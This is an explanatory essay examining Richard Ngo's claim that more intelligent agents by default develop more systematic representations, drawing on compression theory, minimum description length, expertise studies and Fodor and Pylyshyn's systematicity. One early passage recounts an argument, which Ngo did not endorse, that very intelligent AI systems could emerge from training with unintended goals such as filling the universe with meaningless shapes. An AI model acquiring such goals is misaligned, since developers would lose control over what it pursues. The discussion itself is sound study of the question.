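# Whether more intelligent AI agents will by default develop more systematic internal representations

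## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

An intelligent agent, whether a person, an animal or a computer program, carries information about the things it deals with, which it uses to recognise them, predict them or act on them. Researchers call this information the agent's representations. Two agents can know much the same things but represent them quite differently. A child who has memorised the multiplication table and a child who understands multiplication will both answer "fifty-six" to seven times eight, but only the second can work out 23 times 17.

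In 2024 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, proposed that "more intelligent agents will by default have more systematic representations". By "systematic" he meant, loosely, that an agent's representations form a hierarchy in which the agent could work out the many lower ones from simple ones at the top. He supported the proposal with an intuition and an analogy but offered no proof. It was one step in a longer argument about the goals advanced AI systems might end up with, but it concerns minds in general, and its truth doesn't depend on that argument.

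### Representations, weights, training and loss

Much of the evidence on this claim comes from artificial neural networks. A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another. The input might encode the pixels of a photograph or the words of an unfinished sentence. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple rule to the total. A unit with two inputs computes something like max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, w₁ and w₂ the weights, and b an adjustable constant. The units' outputs then go through another round of the same arithmetic. A large language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, has billions of weights and outputs a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next.

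Nobody writes the weights by hand. They start out more or less random, and a procedure called training adjusts them. The training program feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns some probability p to the word that actually follows. The loss is a number for how bad that prediction was. For language models it is usually −log p, so that (with logarithms to base 2) a probability of one half costs 1 bit and a probability of 1 in 1,024 costs 10 bits. The program then calculates, for every weight at once, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and it moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

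w_new = w_old − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss and η is a small number that sets the step size. The program repeats this update over an enormous amount of text. The rule doesn't refer to concepts or hierarchies. If the weights end up in an orderly arrangement, it is because that arrangement lowered the loss, came along with something else that did, or resulted from the weights' starting values.

When a trained network reads the word "hamster", its middle layers produce a pattern of numbers called an activation pattern, which we can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. *Deep Systematicity and Connectionist Representation* ("connectionist" is an older word for neural-network research) gives an example in which the point for a hamster is closer to the point for a mouse than to those for a cat or an elephant. What the network does next depends on that position, so it tends to treat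 a hamster roughly as it treats a mouse, which is about right. A network's representations are these patterns together with the weights that produce them.

Ngo defines a representation broadly, though where to draw the boundary is partly a matter of choice. In his usage, an agent's representation of a dog includes whatever represents fur, a mouth and barking, as well as any single unit that activates when a dog appears, because the term should cover the information the agent needs to use the concept. If the single unit were the whole representation, every concept with its own unit would be equally simple, and it would make no sense to ask which were simpler. One reader replied that "dog" alone is often all you need, for example when you want to know whether the thing across the street is about to bark. That is a reasonable point about what an agent uses on a given occasion, but Ngo's claim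 is about how everything the agent has stored fits together.

However, a network can represent similar things close together without organizing them in a hierarchy. For example, it can place hamsters near mice but have no general concept of rodents from which to infer any facts about either.

### From compression to systematicity

Ngo arrived at his claim by repairing an earlier argument for inner misalignment, in which an AI system comes out of training with goals other than those its developers intended. In a preceding essay, he had reconstructed that argument from the ideas of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI. Ngo made clear that he was not endorsing it. The argument went roughly as follows. As agents become more intelligent, they compress their representations, describing the same information in fewer bits by exploiting its patterns. The simplest goals to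 represent are ones such as filling the universe with copies of some tiny, meaningless shape. So the goals of very intelligent AI systems may converge on something of that sort.

The premise about compression rested on a view of intelligence as "the ability to discover and take advantage of patterns in the world". An agent that recognises a cat in a grid of pixels can store "cat" and the details of this cat that do not fit the pattern, instead of every pixel. Compression software does something broadly similar with a file. Ngo traced the idea to Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who formulated AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, and founded a prize for compressing text. Ngo also thought the success of networks that learn by predicting their own training data vindicated Hutter.

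He deliberately did not tie the premise to any one mechanism. Compression might happen in training, while a system reasons step by step, or through some technique that nobody has invented yet. He argued by analogy that one can believe good science finds compact theories without knowing how scientists came up with a particular theory.

In the follow-up essay, Ngo objected to his own premise on the grounds that heavily compressed knowledge is slow to use, so a capable mind will keep storing many facts that it could in principle derive. Such a mind might acquire simple theories without shrinking. He therefore replaced his claim about the size of representations with one about how they are arranged.

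His example is a park ranger who knows a huge number of facts about the animals in her park and then learns the theory of evolution. The theory gives her knowledge more structure. She has new categories for her old observations, such as costly signalling (a display that convinces because it is hard to fake) and kin altruism (sacrifice on behalf of relatives). She can see that some of her old concepts were approximations to more principled ones, and she can tell when to use which. She can also predict something about an unfamiliar species that moves into the park. In principle she could now forget some of the facts and work them out again when she needed them, but she keeps them because they are useful to have at hand, so her store of knowledge gets no smaller.

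Ngo calls this systematicity, by which he means the degree to which an agent stores its representations in a hierarchy whose lower members it could rederive from simple ones at the top. Intuitively, he says, it is the simplicity of the agent's representations, weighted by how fundamental each one is to its ontology, the set of concepts in which it describes the world. A simple theory of evolution would therefore add a lot to an agent's systematicity, while a disorganised collection of facts about badgers would reduce it only a little. The word has an older use, for the fact that anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". Researchers studying that kind of systematicity have also had trouble separating internal representations from behaviour. According to *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025), most existing tests measure systematic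 behaviour, although the original argument was about representations.

Ngo worded his new premise in more than one way, and the differences matter. He wrote that increasing intelligence "puts pressure on representations to become more systematic", and also that more intelligent agents will by default have more systematic representations. Evidence for the first claim does not by itself establish the second, because a stronger pressure could outweigh this one. Ngo did not think anyone could yet justify the premise rigorously. He asked only whether there were good intuitions in its favour, and accepted it tentatively to see what followed.

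### Minds as organisations

His intuition is that intelligent minds are like high-functioning organisations, and that many of the properties one wants in a mind correspond to properties of such an organisation. He mentions efficient information transfer and conflict resolution. In a firm, a complaint that reaches the sales desk should get to the engineer who can fix the fault. Similarly, an intelligent agent would be able to use a fact it learned in one setting in every other setting where it matters. If sales and production disagree about a delivery date, someone with authority over both should decide, preferably on grounds that both departments could have foreseen. The agent would likewise settle a clash between two rules of thumb by appealing to a more general principle.

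Ngo also uses the analogy to separate his new premise from the one he had abandoned. Simple representations, he suggests, are like companies with few employees, while systematic representations are like companies with few competing power blocs. A company can have either property without the other. A manufacturer with fifty thousand staff and a clear line of command is large but unified, while a five-person partnership split into two camps that no longer speak is small but divided. Like the manufacturer, a mind could hold a vast number of facts and still count as highly systematic.

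Ngo warned against taking the comparison too far, since minds and human organisations face rather different problems and constraints. But in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a collection of brief posts, he takes a bolder position. His inside view is that the principles of agency are "scale-free", so that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can significantly improve technical work on AI alignment, and vice versa. If he is right, the organisation is more than an illustration, because a finding about firms would be evidence about minds. But this is a statement of his outlook, so the analogy still needs separate support.

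Much depends on the word "high-functioning", because actual organisations are often far from unified. *Deficiencies of practical rationality in organizations* (2019) describes them as fragmented in their beliefs, intentions and actions, and draws a loose parallel with a theorem of the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no voting rule that meets a few mild conditions can always turn consistent individual rankings into a consistent group ranking. In the standard illustration, one department ranks three projects A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. A majority then prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A, so the firm's preferences form a cycle. A firm can avoid the cycle by letting its chief executive decide, but this violates Arrow's condition that no single voter dictates the result. That fits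 Ngo's picture of few power blocs quite well.

The analogy still risks circularity. If we identify high-functioning organisations by how cleanly they settle disputes, then it is true by definition that they settle disputes cleanly, and nothing follows about minds. We would need a separate measure of success, such as profit or survival, and would then have to find out whether unified firms do better by it. A related question also has no uniform answer in theory. In the formal model of *A Contingency Theory of Representational Complexity in Organizations*, the best level of complexity for a firm's representation of its task environment depends on how complex and uncertain that environment is, and on how much experience the firm has. This does not contradict Ngo, because a complex representation may still be systematic if it rests on a few principles. But it is an example of efficient representation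 depending on circumstances, and Ngo's claim requires the answers to tend in the same direction across very different minds.

Brains and firms also differ in structure. According to *How Group Minds Differ*, human brains devote roughly similar resources to their different levels of abstraction, while standard formal organisations devote far fewer to the higher levels. A chief executive has limited time, so a firm has to send up short summaries and keep most disputes from reaching the top. A brain that devotes as much to abstract thought as to perception has a milder bottleneck or none, so the rules firms use to cope with theirs may not carry over.

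### What has to be true for the claim to hold

Ngo's reasoning combines three claims. The first is that some general principles of efficient information transfer and conflict resolution hold even for minds built in very different ways. The second is that these principles favour systematic representations over other arrangements. The third is that some process makes minds conform more closely to the principles as they become more intelligent. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

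The easiest premise to accept is perhaps that general principles exist, at least for information. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in the 1940s that every noisy channel, whether a telephone wire or a nerve, has a maximum rate at which it can carry messages reliably. Ngo himself only says what we should expect "insofar as" there are such principles.

It is much less clear whether the principles favour systematicity. Shannon's limit applies to bits, regardless of how an agent's concepts depend on one another. An agent could also resolve its conflicts efficiently without any hierarchy of ideas, for example by ranking its rules in a fixed order, or by keeping two clashing rules separate so that they never interact.

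Firms have managers who reorganise them and competitors who may drive the badly organised ones out of business. A neural network has the training rule above, which responds to inefficiency only where it affects the loss. If a network with spare capacity stores the same fact in ten places, the nine extra copies don't raise the loss. Ngo's relaxed attitude to mechanism was easier to defend when his premise was about compression, because a language model's loss can at least be measured in bits, while ordinary training includes no measure of systematicity.

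The three parts also matter for interpreting evidence. If researchers found that the more capable networks they examined always had more systematic representations, this would support Ngo's conclusion, but his explanation might still be wrong. Language models learn from textbooks and encyclopaedias, in which people have already organised their knowledge under general principles, and a better learner might simply absorb more of that organisation.

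### "By default" and "more intelligent"

"By default" means without anyone deliberately designing or training for the property. This is weaker than "necessarily", because there can be exceptions and people can set out to prevent the outcome. It is much stronger than "possibly", which would be true even if systematic representations appeared only after an engineer built a hierarchy into the network or rewarded it for having one. In a borderline case, a company trains its model on mathematical proofs because customers want mathematics. Any resulting systematicity still counts as a default because the company wasn't aiming for it, but it depends on the training tasks and might not appear with different ones.

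Researchers who compare neural networks can mean at least four things by "more intelligent": that a model is larger (has more weights), has trained for longer, can handle a wider range of tasks, or scores higher on tests. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, an essay on whether intelligence is a coherent concept, compares intelligence to physical strength. Arms and legs have different muscles, but people with strong arms tend to have strong legs because the muscles are similar, belong to one body, and respond together to age, hormones and exercise. Something similar holds for AI models, since developers tend to increase size, training and breadth together, and test scores rise with them. This correlation makes it reasonable to talk loosely of more intelligent models, though the four senses are not interchangeable.

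Measuring intelligence by model size, length of training, test scores or range of tasks can lead to opposite predictions about systematicity. Extra weights give a network more room to store answers separately, so it would not need general principles. A wider range of tasks, with the number of weights held fixed, makes it harder to store a separate solution for each. A higher test score may mean that the model understands the subject better or that it had already seen the questions. Ngo's notion of intelligence, finding and exploiting patterns, is closest to the ability to handle a wide range of unfamiliar tasks, and model size and length of training are at most causes of that ability. An experiment that varies one of the four measures and holds the others fixed can show whether systematicity changes with it. Comparing last year's small model with this year's large one changes all four at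 once, so it can't separate their effects.

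## Why is it not enough to say that smarter minds compress more?

Ngo gave up the premise that agents compress their representations as they become more intelligent. There were good reasons to believe it, since prediction and compression are mathematically almost the same task, and prediction is a large part of what people mean by intelligence. But a better predictor shortens the description of its data, and an agent can do that while its own store of knowledge grows.

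### Turning predictions into bits

A language model's loss, −log₂ p, is also the number of bits needed to record an event to which a predictor gave probability p. Suppose a weather station has to send a record of eight days, four dry and then four wet, in as few bits as possible, and that the station and the receiver use the same predictor. Predictor A gives "dry" and "wet" a probability of 1/2 every day, so each day takes 1 bit and the whole record takes 8. Predictor B uses the fact that weather tends to persist. The first day still takes 1 bit, but after that B gives a probability of 7/8 to the previous day's weather. The six days that repeat the previous day's weather take −log₂(7/8) ≈ 0.19 bits each, and the change on day five takes 3 bits, for a total of about 5.2. If the weather had alternated daily, B would have needed 22 bits, so it saves space only when the data has the pattern it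 assumes.

A sender can't transmit 0.19 of a bit, so a method called arithmetic coding encodes the record as a whole. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 into slices, one for each possible record, each as wide as that record's probability. Under B, our record gets a slice about 0.028 wide. The sender transmits a binary fraction that falls inside the slice, which takes about −log₂ 0.028 ≈ 5.2 digits, plus at most 2 for rounding. The receiver draws the same slices and finds the one containing the fraction. For a whole book the rounding is negligible, and the length of the file is the sum of the losses that a language model's training is designed to reduce. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes current training methods as having a maximum-compression objective.

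A compressor can also be used as a predictor. If adding an "e" to a text makes the compressed file 3 bits longer, and adding a "z" makes it 10 bits longer, we can treat "e" as 2⁷ = 128 times more probable than "z". Delétang and colleagues used this method to make gzip, an ordinary file-compression program, complete half-finished pictures. Its completions were much noisier than a language model's.

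*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) proves that a compressor that preserves alphabetical order, giving alphabetically earlier texts earlier codes, can be converted into a next-word predictor that is at least as good. Converting a predictor into a compressor adds at most 2 bits. If a compressor doesn't preserve alphabetical order, converting it into a predictor can fail badly, provided that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, as cryptographers widely believe. For example, suppose a file begins with a million characters of gibberish generated from a short password, and gives the password on its last line. A compressor that reads the whole file can keep only the password. A predictor that reads from left to right must guess the gibberish before it reaches the password, and no practical amount of computing will help it. So prediction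 and compression are equivalent for an agent with unlimited computing power, but not necessarily for any other agent.

### The case for intelligence as compression

Hutter's prize for compressing text rests on the premise that the ability to compress is equivalent to intelligence. The prize originally inspired *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), which uses a neural network to approximate the best possible compressor.

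The theoretical argument goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 described a predictor that averages the predictions of every possible program. A program q that is ℓ(q) bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ(q), so short programs count for more. Because the average includes q with at least that weight, the Solomonoff predictor S satisfies

−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q)

on any data x. If some 1,000-bit program can exploit a pattern in the data, Solomonoff's predictor will also exploit it, at an extra cost of at most 1,000 bits however long the data go on. In this sense a perfect compressor would be good at everything that involves prediction. Unfortunately no computer can run it.

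Language models offer a more practical test. Delétang and colleagues gave image and speech data to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained mainly on text. It compressed the images to under half their size, compared with 58.5% for the specialised format PNG, and it also beat the audio format FLAC on speech. Huang, Zhang and colleagues compared 31 language models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024). They measured how many bits each model needed per character of recent text, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Models that needed fewer bits scored higher, with a correlation of about −0.95 in each area.

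The shape of this relationship is in dispute. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, tested code models on a broader set of tasks, including repairing and explaining programs. They found that the logarithm of the score, rather than the score itself, is linear in compression, and suggest that earlier researchers had seen only the tail of the curve. But the curve still ranks the models in the same order, so the main finding stands.

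According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, a prevailing view is that effective compression can give rise to intelligence. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) extends this idea to systems that use tools and feedback, since these can do much more than the model inside them can alone.

Philosophers have been less willing to equate compression with understanding. In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) note that Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws, whereas a clever stenographer could have shortened the same records with abbreviations and learned nothing about the planets. They hold that understanding something means having a mental model of how its parts relate. Someone with such a model doesn't need to store what they can predict, so compression is a by-product of understanding,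 or what Queloz and Beckmann call its "representational shadow".

A defender of Hutter could answer that the stenographer is a poor compressor, because shorthand needs another page for every few pages of new observations, while Kepler still needs only his three laws and a note of the errors. That seems right, at least for this example.

Queloz and Beckmann have another argument, which this reply doesn't address. People have to teach and to show others that they are competent, and both are easier with a few principles they can state in conversation. Human understanding therefore takes that form partly for social reasons. A system trained only to predict has no such need, so Queloz and Beckmann expect it to drift towards "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complicated to follow. Their argument is philosophical and no experiment supports it, and they accept that limited memory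 also favours simple principles. But if they are right, this is also a problem for Ngo's argument, because the park ranger's tidy hierarchy may come more from how people teach evolution than from her intelligence.

### Which thing gets shorter?

The language model Chinchilla compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size, against 32.3% for gzip, but the 8.3% leaves out the size of the model. Decompressing the file requires Chinchilla itself, whose 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. When Delétang and colleagues included the weights, the rate came to 14,008%, or about 140 times the size of the original.

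Huang and colleagues reply that the 140 gigabytes of weights become negligible once the model has compressed enough text. That is fair when measuring total compression, but the premise Ngo abandoned was about the agent's own representations, which are in those weights. Training normally doesn't change the number of weights. The correlation between compression and test scores therefore shows that better models give shorter descriptions of text, but not whether they do so with a few general principles or a vast collection of special cases.

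Statisticians have a criterion that charges for both. Under the minimum description length principle, the best model H of some data x is the one that minimises

L(H) − log₂ P(x | H)

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and the second term is the number needed to describe the data with its help. An additional concept earns its place if it saves more bits in the data than it takes up in the model. Even this criterion ignores how long the model takes to run.

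### Remembering what one could work out

Ngo's own objection to his premise was that deriving facts from a compressed theory can be too slow. In principle, chemistry follows from the Standard Model, the theory of elementary particles and the forces between them, except gravity. But a chemist remembers the boiling point of ethanol or looks it up, because deriving it from the Standard Model every time would take too long.

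Prime numbers make the trade-off between size and speed easy to calculate. A table with one bit for each number up to a million, marking whether it is prime, takes up a million bits. A program that tests a number by trying every possible divisor might take up 1,000. To establish that 999,983 is prime, the program has to do 998 divisions, one for each number from 2 to 999, while the table takes one lookup. The program is a thousand times smaller and, for large primes, about a thousand times slower.

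The usual measure of compressibility, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that outputs some object, however long that program runs. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a version that charges for time:

Kt(x) = min over programs p that output x of { |p| + log₂ t(p) }

where |p| is the program's length in bits and t(p) the number of steps it takes. Working out the whole table of primes by trial division takes at most about a billion divisions, or 2³⁰, so time adds roughly 30 bits to the program's 1,000. Printing the table from a stored copy costs over a million. Levin's measure thus still favours the short program by a huge margin, because doubling the running time adds only a single bit.

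That is reasonable for a job done once, but an agent that needs the same knowledge all day repeats the derivation every time. A cruder measure would add the number of bits stored to the number of steps taken over all the questions asked. If we arbitrarily count one stored bit as equal to one step, the table has the lower total after about 1,000 questions about large primes. An agent that expects more questions than that should keep the table, even if it also knows the rule.

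The physicist Charles Bennett introduced a measure called logical depth, which helps identify what is worth remembering. An object's logical depth is roughly the time that its shortest program, or one nearly as short, takes to produce it. A row of a million zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow because its shortest program simply contains the string. A deep object has a short program that takes a very long time to run. Chemistry, as derived from the Standard Model, is presumably an example. An agent that often needs a deep object should remember it rather than recompute it each time.

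Work from 2026 makes the observer's limits part of the definition of information. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, consider all programs that can assign probabilities to some data X within a time limit T, and choose the one with the shortest combined description:

P* = argmin { |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] }

This is the minimum description length principle with a limit on computing time. The length of the selected program, |P*|, is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with that much time can use. The other term measures what that observer still can't predict. A well-encrypted message, for example, has almost no epiplexity for someone without the key, and looks like noise to them.

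An observer with limited time may need a longer program than the one that generated the data. In the Game of Life, for example, cells on a grid switch on or off at each step according to how many of their neighbours are on. An observer with unlimited time needs only these rules, which fit in a sentence or two. But the rules also give rise to small shapes called gliders, which move one cell diagonally every four steps. Someone who knows about gliders can predict that one will move 1,000 cells diagonally in 4,000 steps, as long as nothing gets in its way. Someone who knows only the rules has to update the grid 4,000 times. An observer with limited time therefore does better to learn about gliders and their collisions, even though this knowledge follows from the rules and makes the stored program longer. Finzi and colleagues make a similar point about the game-playing program AlphaZero, whose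 networks are large even though it learned only from short rules and games against itself.

A more intelligent agent may therefore store either less knowledge or more. An agent with vastly more computing time could, in the extreme, discard everything about gliders and keep only the rules. An agent with more experience will usually have more to store, since epiplexity typically grows with the size of the dataset. Epiplexity also measures only the amount of structure, so a program made of a thousand unrelated tricks can have the same epiplexity as one with a few principles and many worked-out consequences.

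### Knowing about more things

Even if we ignore speed, a smarter agent may have a larger store of representations because it represents things that a less intelligent agent doesn't. A commenter on Ngo's argument compared himself with a mouse and with the mathematician Terence Tao. He is more intelligent than a mouse, but it would be odd to say that he has a more compressed representation of differential calculus, because the mouse has none. Tao probably represents calculus more compactly than the commenter does, but he also represents a great deal of mathematics that the commenter cannot, so Tao's representations may well be more complex in total.

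A smarter agent can represent each subject more compactly and still store more in total, because it may know more subjects. Suppose one agent knows 10 subjects and uses 100 units of storage for each, while a smarter one knows 50 subjects and uses 40 units for each. The smarter agent uses less storage for every subject they share, but its total is 2,000 units, twice the other agent's 1,000.

Compression theory itself leads us to expect that an agent can use a larger model when it has to make sense of more of the world, even if saving bits is all that matters. Delétang and colleagues trained small networks of various sizes on Wikipedia text and counted the weights as part of the compressed file. They found a best size for each amount of text, beyond which extra weights added more bits than they saved. The best size went up when there was more text to compress.

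The comparison between species is weaker evidence than it looks, because a human brain is also far bigger than a mouse's. Tao and the commenter have brains of roughly the same size, and Tao's mathematics might take up room that other people use for something else. The commenter claimed only that a larger total was plausible, but that is enough to mean we can't infer "smaller" from "more intelligent".

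### What experts keep in their heads

We can check both objections against research on human expertise. But experts differ from novices mainly in training, so this research shows how a mind changes as it masters a subject, and is weaker evidence about differences in general intelligence.

The best-known result supports the idea that experts organise their knowledge under principles. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser (1981) asked advanced physics students and beginners to sort textbook problems by how they would solve them. The beginners tended to put inclined planes in one pile and springs in another. The advanced students tended to sort by physical law, so a spring problem and a slope problem could both go under conservation of energy. This is roughly what Ngo would predict, but physics courses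 teach those laws explicitly, so the students didn't have to arrive at the arrangement themselves. The task also didn't measure how much else people remember, and a physicist who files a problem under conservation of energy may also recall dozens of similar problems.

Chess masters seem to remember a great many cases. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position for a few seconds and asked them to reconstruct it. A master did far better than weaker players when the position came from a real game, but had little advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Chase and Simon concluded that masters recognise familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks. Later estimates suggest that a master knows tens of thousands of chunks.

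Chunks compress the description of a chess position by enlarging the player's long-term memory. Specifying four pieces separately takes about 38 bits, because each requires a kind of piece (12 options) and a square (64 options). A player who has memorised 50,000 chunks can specify one of them with about 16 bits. The rules of chess fit on a page and in principle determine the best move in every position, but working it out from the rules would take far too long, so masters store patterns instead.

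Everyday human concepts don't look maximally compressed either. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared the categories of more than 40 language models with human judgements about 1,049 items, such as whether a robin is a typical bird. The models broadly reproduced the human categories but were poor at judging which members were typical. They also scored as more efficient than people on a measure that rewards few bits and tight clusters. The comparison is a little unfair, because it measures tightness in the models' own space of activation patterns, which human categories had no reason to fit. Still, if people keep distinctions that a stricter compressor would discard, more compression does not always mean more intelligence.

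A weaker version of the premise is still plausible, which is that smarter minds have compact principles for much of what they know, along with other knowledge. Ngo's claim about systematicity is meant to describe how the principles and the rest fit together.

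## What could "systematic" mean, and how could it be measured?

In Ngo's example, a park ranger learns the theory of evolution, forgets nothing, and ends up with better organised knowledge. That seems right, but we can't tell from one example how to compare the knowledge of two rangers, or of two neural networks. Ngo called his definition loose and hoped to make it more precise later.

His two descriptions of systematicity, as derivability from simple ideas at the top and as simplicity weighted by how fundamental each representation is, can also conflict. Someone whose most basic belief is that all is one has a very simple idea at the top of her ontology, but she can't derive any facts about squirrels from it. She scores well on weighted simplicity and badly on derivability. The ranger's gains come from what she can derive, so derivability is the better place to start.

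### A score for the park ranger

Some invented numbers make the example easier to work with. Suppose the ranger knows 200 facts about her animals, and each takes 20 bits to record, enough to pick out one possibility from about a million. Her knowledge then takes up 4,000 bits. The theory of evolution takes another 300 bits to state (a realistic figure would be far higher). For 150 of her facts, the theory narrows the million possibilities down to 16, so that 4 bits are enough to specify each one. For example, once she knows that animals tend to take risks for close relatives, she can nearly predict which ground squirrels will give alarm calls. The other 50 facts, such as where the badgers dug their latest sett, have nothing to do with the theory and still take 20 bits each. The shortest version of her knowledge is now

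300 + (150 × 4) + (50 × 20) = 1,900 bits

But she keeps the original 4,000 bits and adds the theory, for a total of 4,300. Her store of knowledge has grown, although she could now work out most of it, at least approximately, from a small part.

One candidate for a measure of systematicity is the proportion of her original 4,000 bits that she could save:

S = 1 − [L(T) + Σ L(fᵢ | T)] / Σ L(fᵢ) = 1 − 1,900/4,000 = 0.525

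L(T) is the length of the theory, L(fᵢ) is the length of a fact on its own, and L(fᵢ | T) is the length of what the theory leaves unspecified about that fact. The formula applies the minimum description length principle to an agent's knowledge. Ngo doesn't propose a formula, but this one has some of the right properties. The ranger scores 0 before she learns the theory. If she had learned a 300-bit theory about ghosts that predicted nothing, she would score −0.075. A short theory that implied nearly everything she knew would bring her close to 1.

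The score also has the unwanted property of counting an agent as more systematic simply for knowing more. If the ranger knew 400 facts and the theory still covered three-quarters of them, she would score 0.5625, because the theory would be the same size but spread over more facts. Comparisons between agents are therefore fair only if they use the same set of facts.

If she memorised 1,000 unrelated facts about badgers, her score would fall to about 0.09. That seems too large a drop if we weight representations by how fundamental they are, as Ngo suggests, since little else she knows depends on these facts. We could weight each fact by how many others depend on it, but the score would then depend heavily on how we chose the weights.

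We also have to count each fact only once. Otherwise, a ranger who had copied the same 200 facts into ten notebooks could shorten her records by about 90% without any theory, just by discarding nine of them.

A more serious problem is that the number of bits depends on the language we write in. The ranger would score about 0.60 in a language with a 10-bit word for the whole theory of evolution, but slightly below zero in one that took 2,500 bits to express it. For a large enough body of knowledge, the choice of language makes little difference, because a theorem guarantees that we can translate between any two general-purpose programming languages with a program of fixed length. But that program might easily be longer than 1,900 bits, in which case the theorem is no help in scoring the ranger.

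The score also leaves out the time it takes to derive a fact, which is why the ranger keeps her facts. Perhaps most importantly, it leaves out whether she uses the theory. A colleague who knows the same 200 facts and crammed the same theory for an exam, but never thinks about it at work, would also score 0.525. The formula compares the contents of his beliefs with one another, so it would give the same result even if he had never noticed any connection between them. It measures how systematic his knowledge could be, given what he knows. In Ngo's example, the ranger also knows when to use which concept and what to expect of an animal she has never seen.

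### Thoughts that come in families

In the older sense of the word, thought is systematic if anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". This sense comes from *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), in which Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn attacked neural-network theories of the mind. They contrasted knowing a language with memorising an enormous phrase book. You can learn any entry in a phrase book without learning the rest, so you might learn how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without learning how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, whereas a native speaker who can say one can also say the other.

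Fodor and Pylyshyn explain systematicity by pointing out that sentences have parts. Suppose a speaker knows that "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases, that "loves" is a verb, and that a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase make a sentence. She can then form "John loves the girl", "the girl loves John", and the two sentences in which someone loves themselves, because the same rule produces all four. The parts also have to mean roughly the same thing wherever they occur, a condition called compositionality. Idioms don't meet this condition, so knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean doesn't help much in understanding "kicked the bucket".

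Fodor and Pylyshyn then apply the same argument to thoughts. Nobody's mind consists of the ability to think 74 unrelated thoughts. They are also prepared to bet that if you can teach an animal to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, you can teach it to choose the reverse. If the thoughts that John loves the girl and that the girl loves John are represented with the same parts, it is no surprise that anyone who can think one can think the other. But a neural network might have one unit for John-as-lover and another for John-as-beloved, and having one doesn't imply having the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that someone could build a symbol-manipulating machine out of network units, but they object that networks in general don't guarantee systematicity and so can't explain why minds always have it.

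This is quite different from what Ngo means. Before the ranger learned about evolution, she could think that the hawk fears the magpie as easily as that the magpie fears the hawk. She had full compositional systematicity and a score of 0. For the opposite case, consider the tide-predicting machines of the nineteenth century. These added up regular waves, each with a height A, a speed ω and a starting point φ:

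h(t) = h₀ + Σ Aᵢ cos(ωᵢt + φᵢ)

A tide-predicting machine could predict every high tide for years ahead from a few dozen constants, so it does well on derivation. But it cannot represent the sea pulling on the moon instead of the moon pulling on the sea.

The two properties are still related. To apply "animals take risks for close relatives" to a species she has never met, the ranger has to fit the new species into a general pattern, which takes the kind of ability Fodor and Pylyshyn describe. A mind probably needs some compositional systematicity to apply general principles to new cases, but it can have plenty of it and still know only unconnected facts.

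In 1994 the cognitive scientist Robert Hadley distinguished levels of systematicity by how much a sentence can differ from those a learner has met before and still be processed. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, a survey by Ivan Vegner, Sydelle de Souza and colleagues, uses his levels to classify tests of AI models. A learner with weak systematicity can process new combinations of words if it has seen each word in the same position before. After "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim", it can process "Mary loves John", because it has seen Mary as a subject and John as an object. A quasi-systematic learner can also do this with sentences inside other sentences, such as "Jim knows that Mary loves John", if it has met both structures before. A strongly systematic learner can also process words in positions where it has never seen them. If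 it has met "Ann" only as the object of a verb, it can still understand "Ann loves Jim". Hadley thought this level was the closest to what people do.

The levels differ greatly in how many examples a learner needs. Ten names and the verb "loves" make 100 sentences, including those in which people love themselves. A learner with a phrase book needs all 100. A weakly systematic learner needs only ten, enough to show each name once as subject and once as object. A strongly systematic learner that already knows the sentence pattern needs only five, in which each name appears once in either position. As Vegner and colleagues point out, the training data a learner needs should grow in proportion to the number of concepts if the learner is systematic, and exponentially if it isn't. How fast an agent learns is therefore some evidence of how systematic it is.

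One limitation of Fodor and Pylyshyn's symbols is that a basic symbol such as "cat", unlike a sentence, has no parts, so nothing in its form makes it more like "dog" than like "elephant". *Deep Systematicity and Connectionist Representation* uses the term "deep systematicity" for representations whose form reflects their meaning at every level, even for the simplest concepts. For example, a network can place similar animals close together, so that the internal structure of their representations reflects what they have in common.

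### Behaviour and representation

Hadley's levels concern what a learner can do, but Fodor and Pylyshyn were arguing about what goes on inside it. Psychologists can't observe memory or understanding directly, so they have long had to choose behaviours to stand in for them. Vegner and colleagues give the example of a task in which an animal sees a pair of identical shapes and has to choose another identical pair over a pair of different shapes. Researchers took success as a sign that the animal understood "same" and "different". Later experiments showed that some animals solved the task by responding to the amount of variety in a set of items, without comparing the items.

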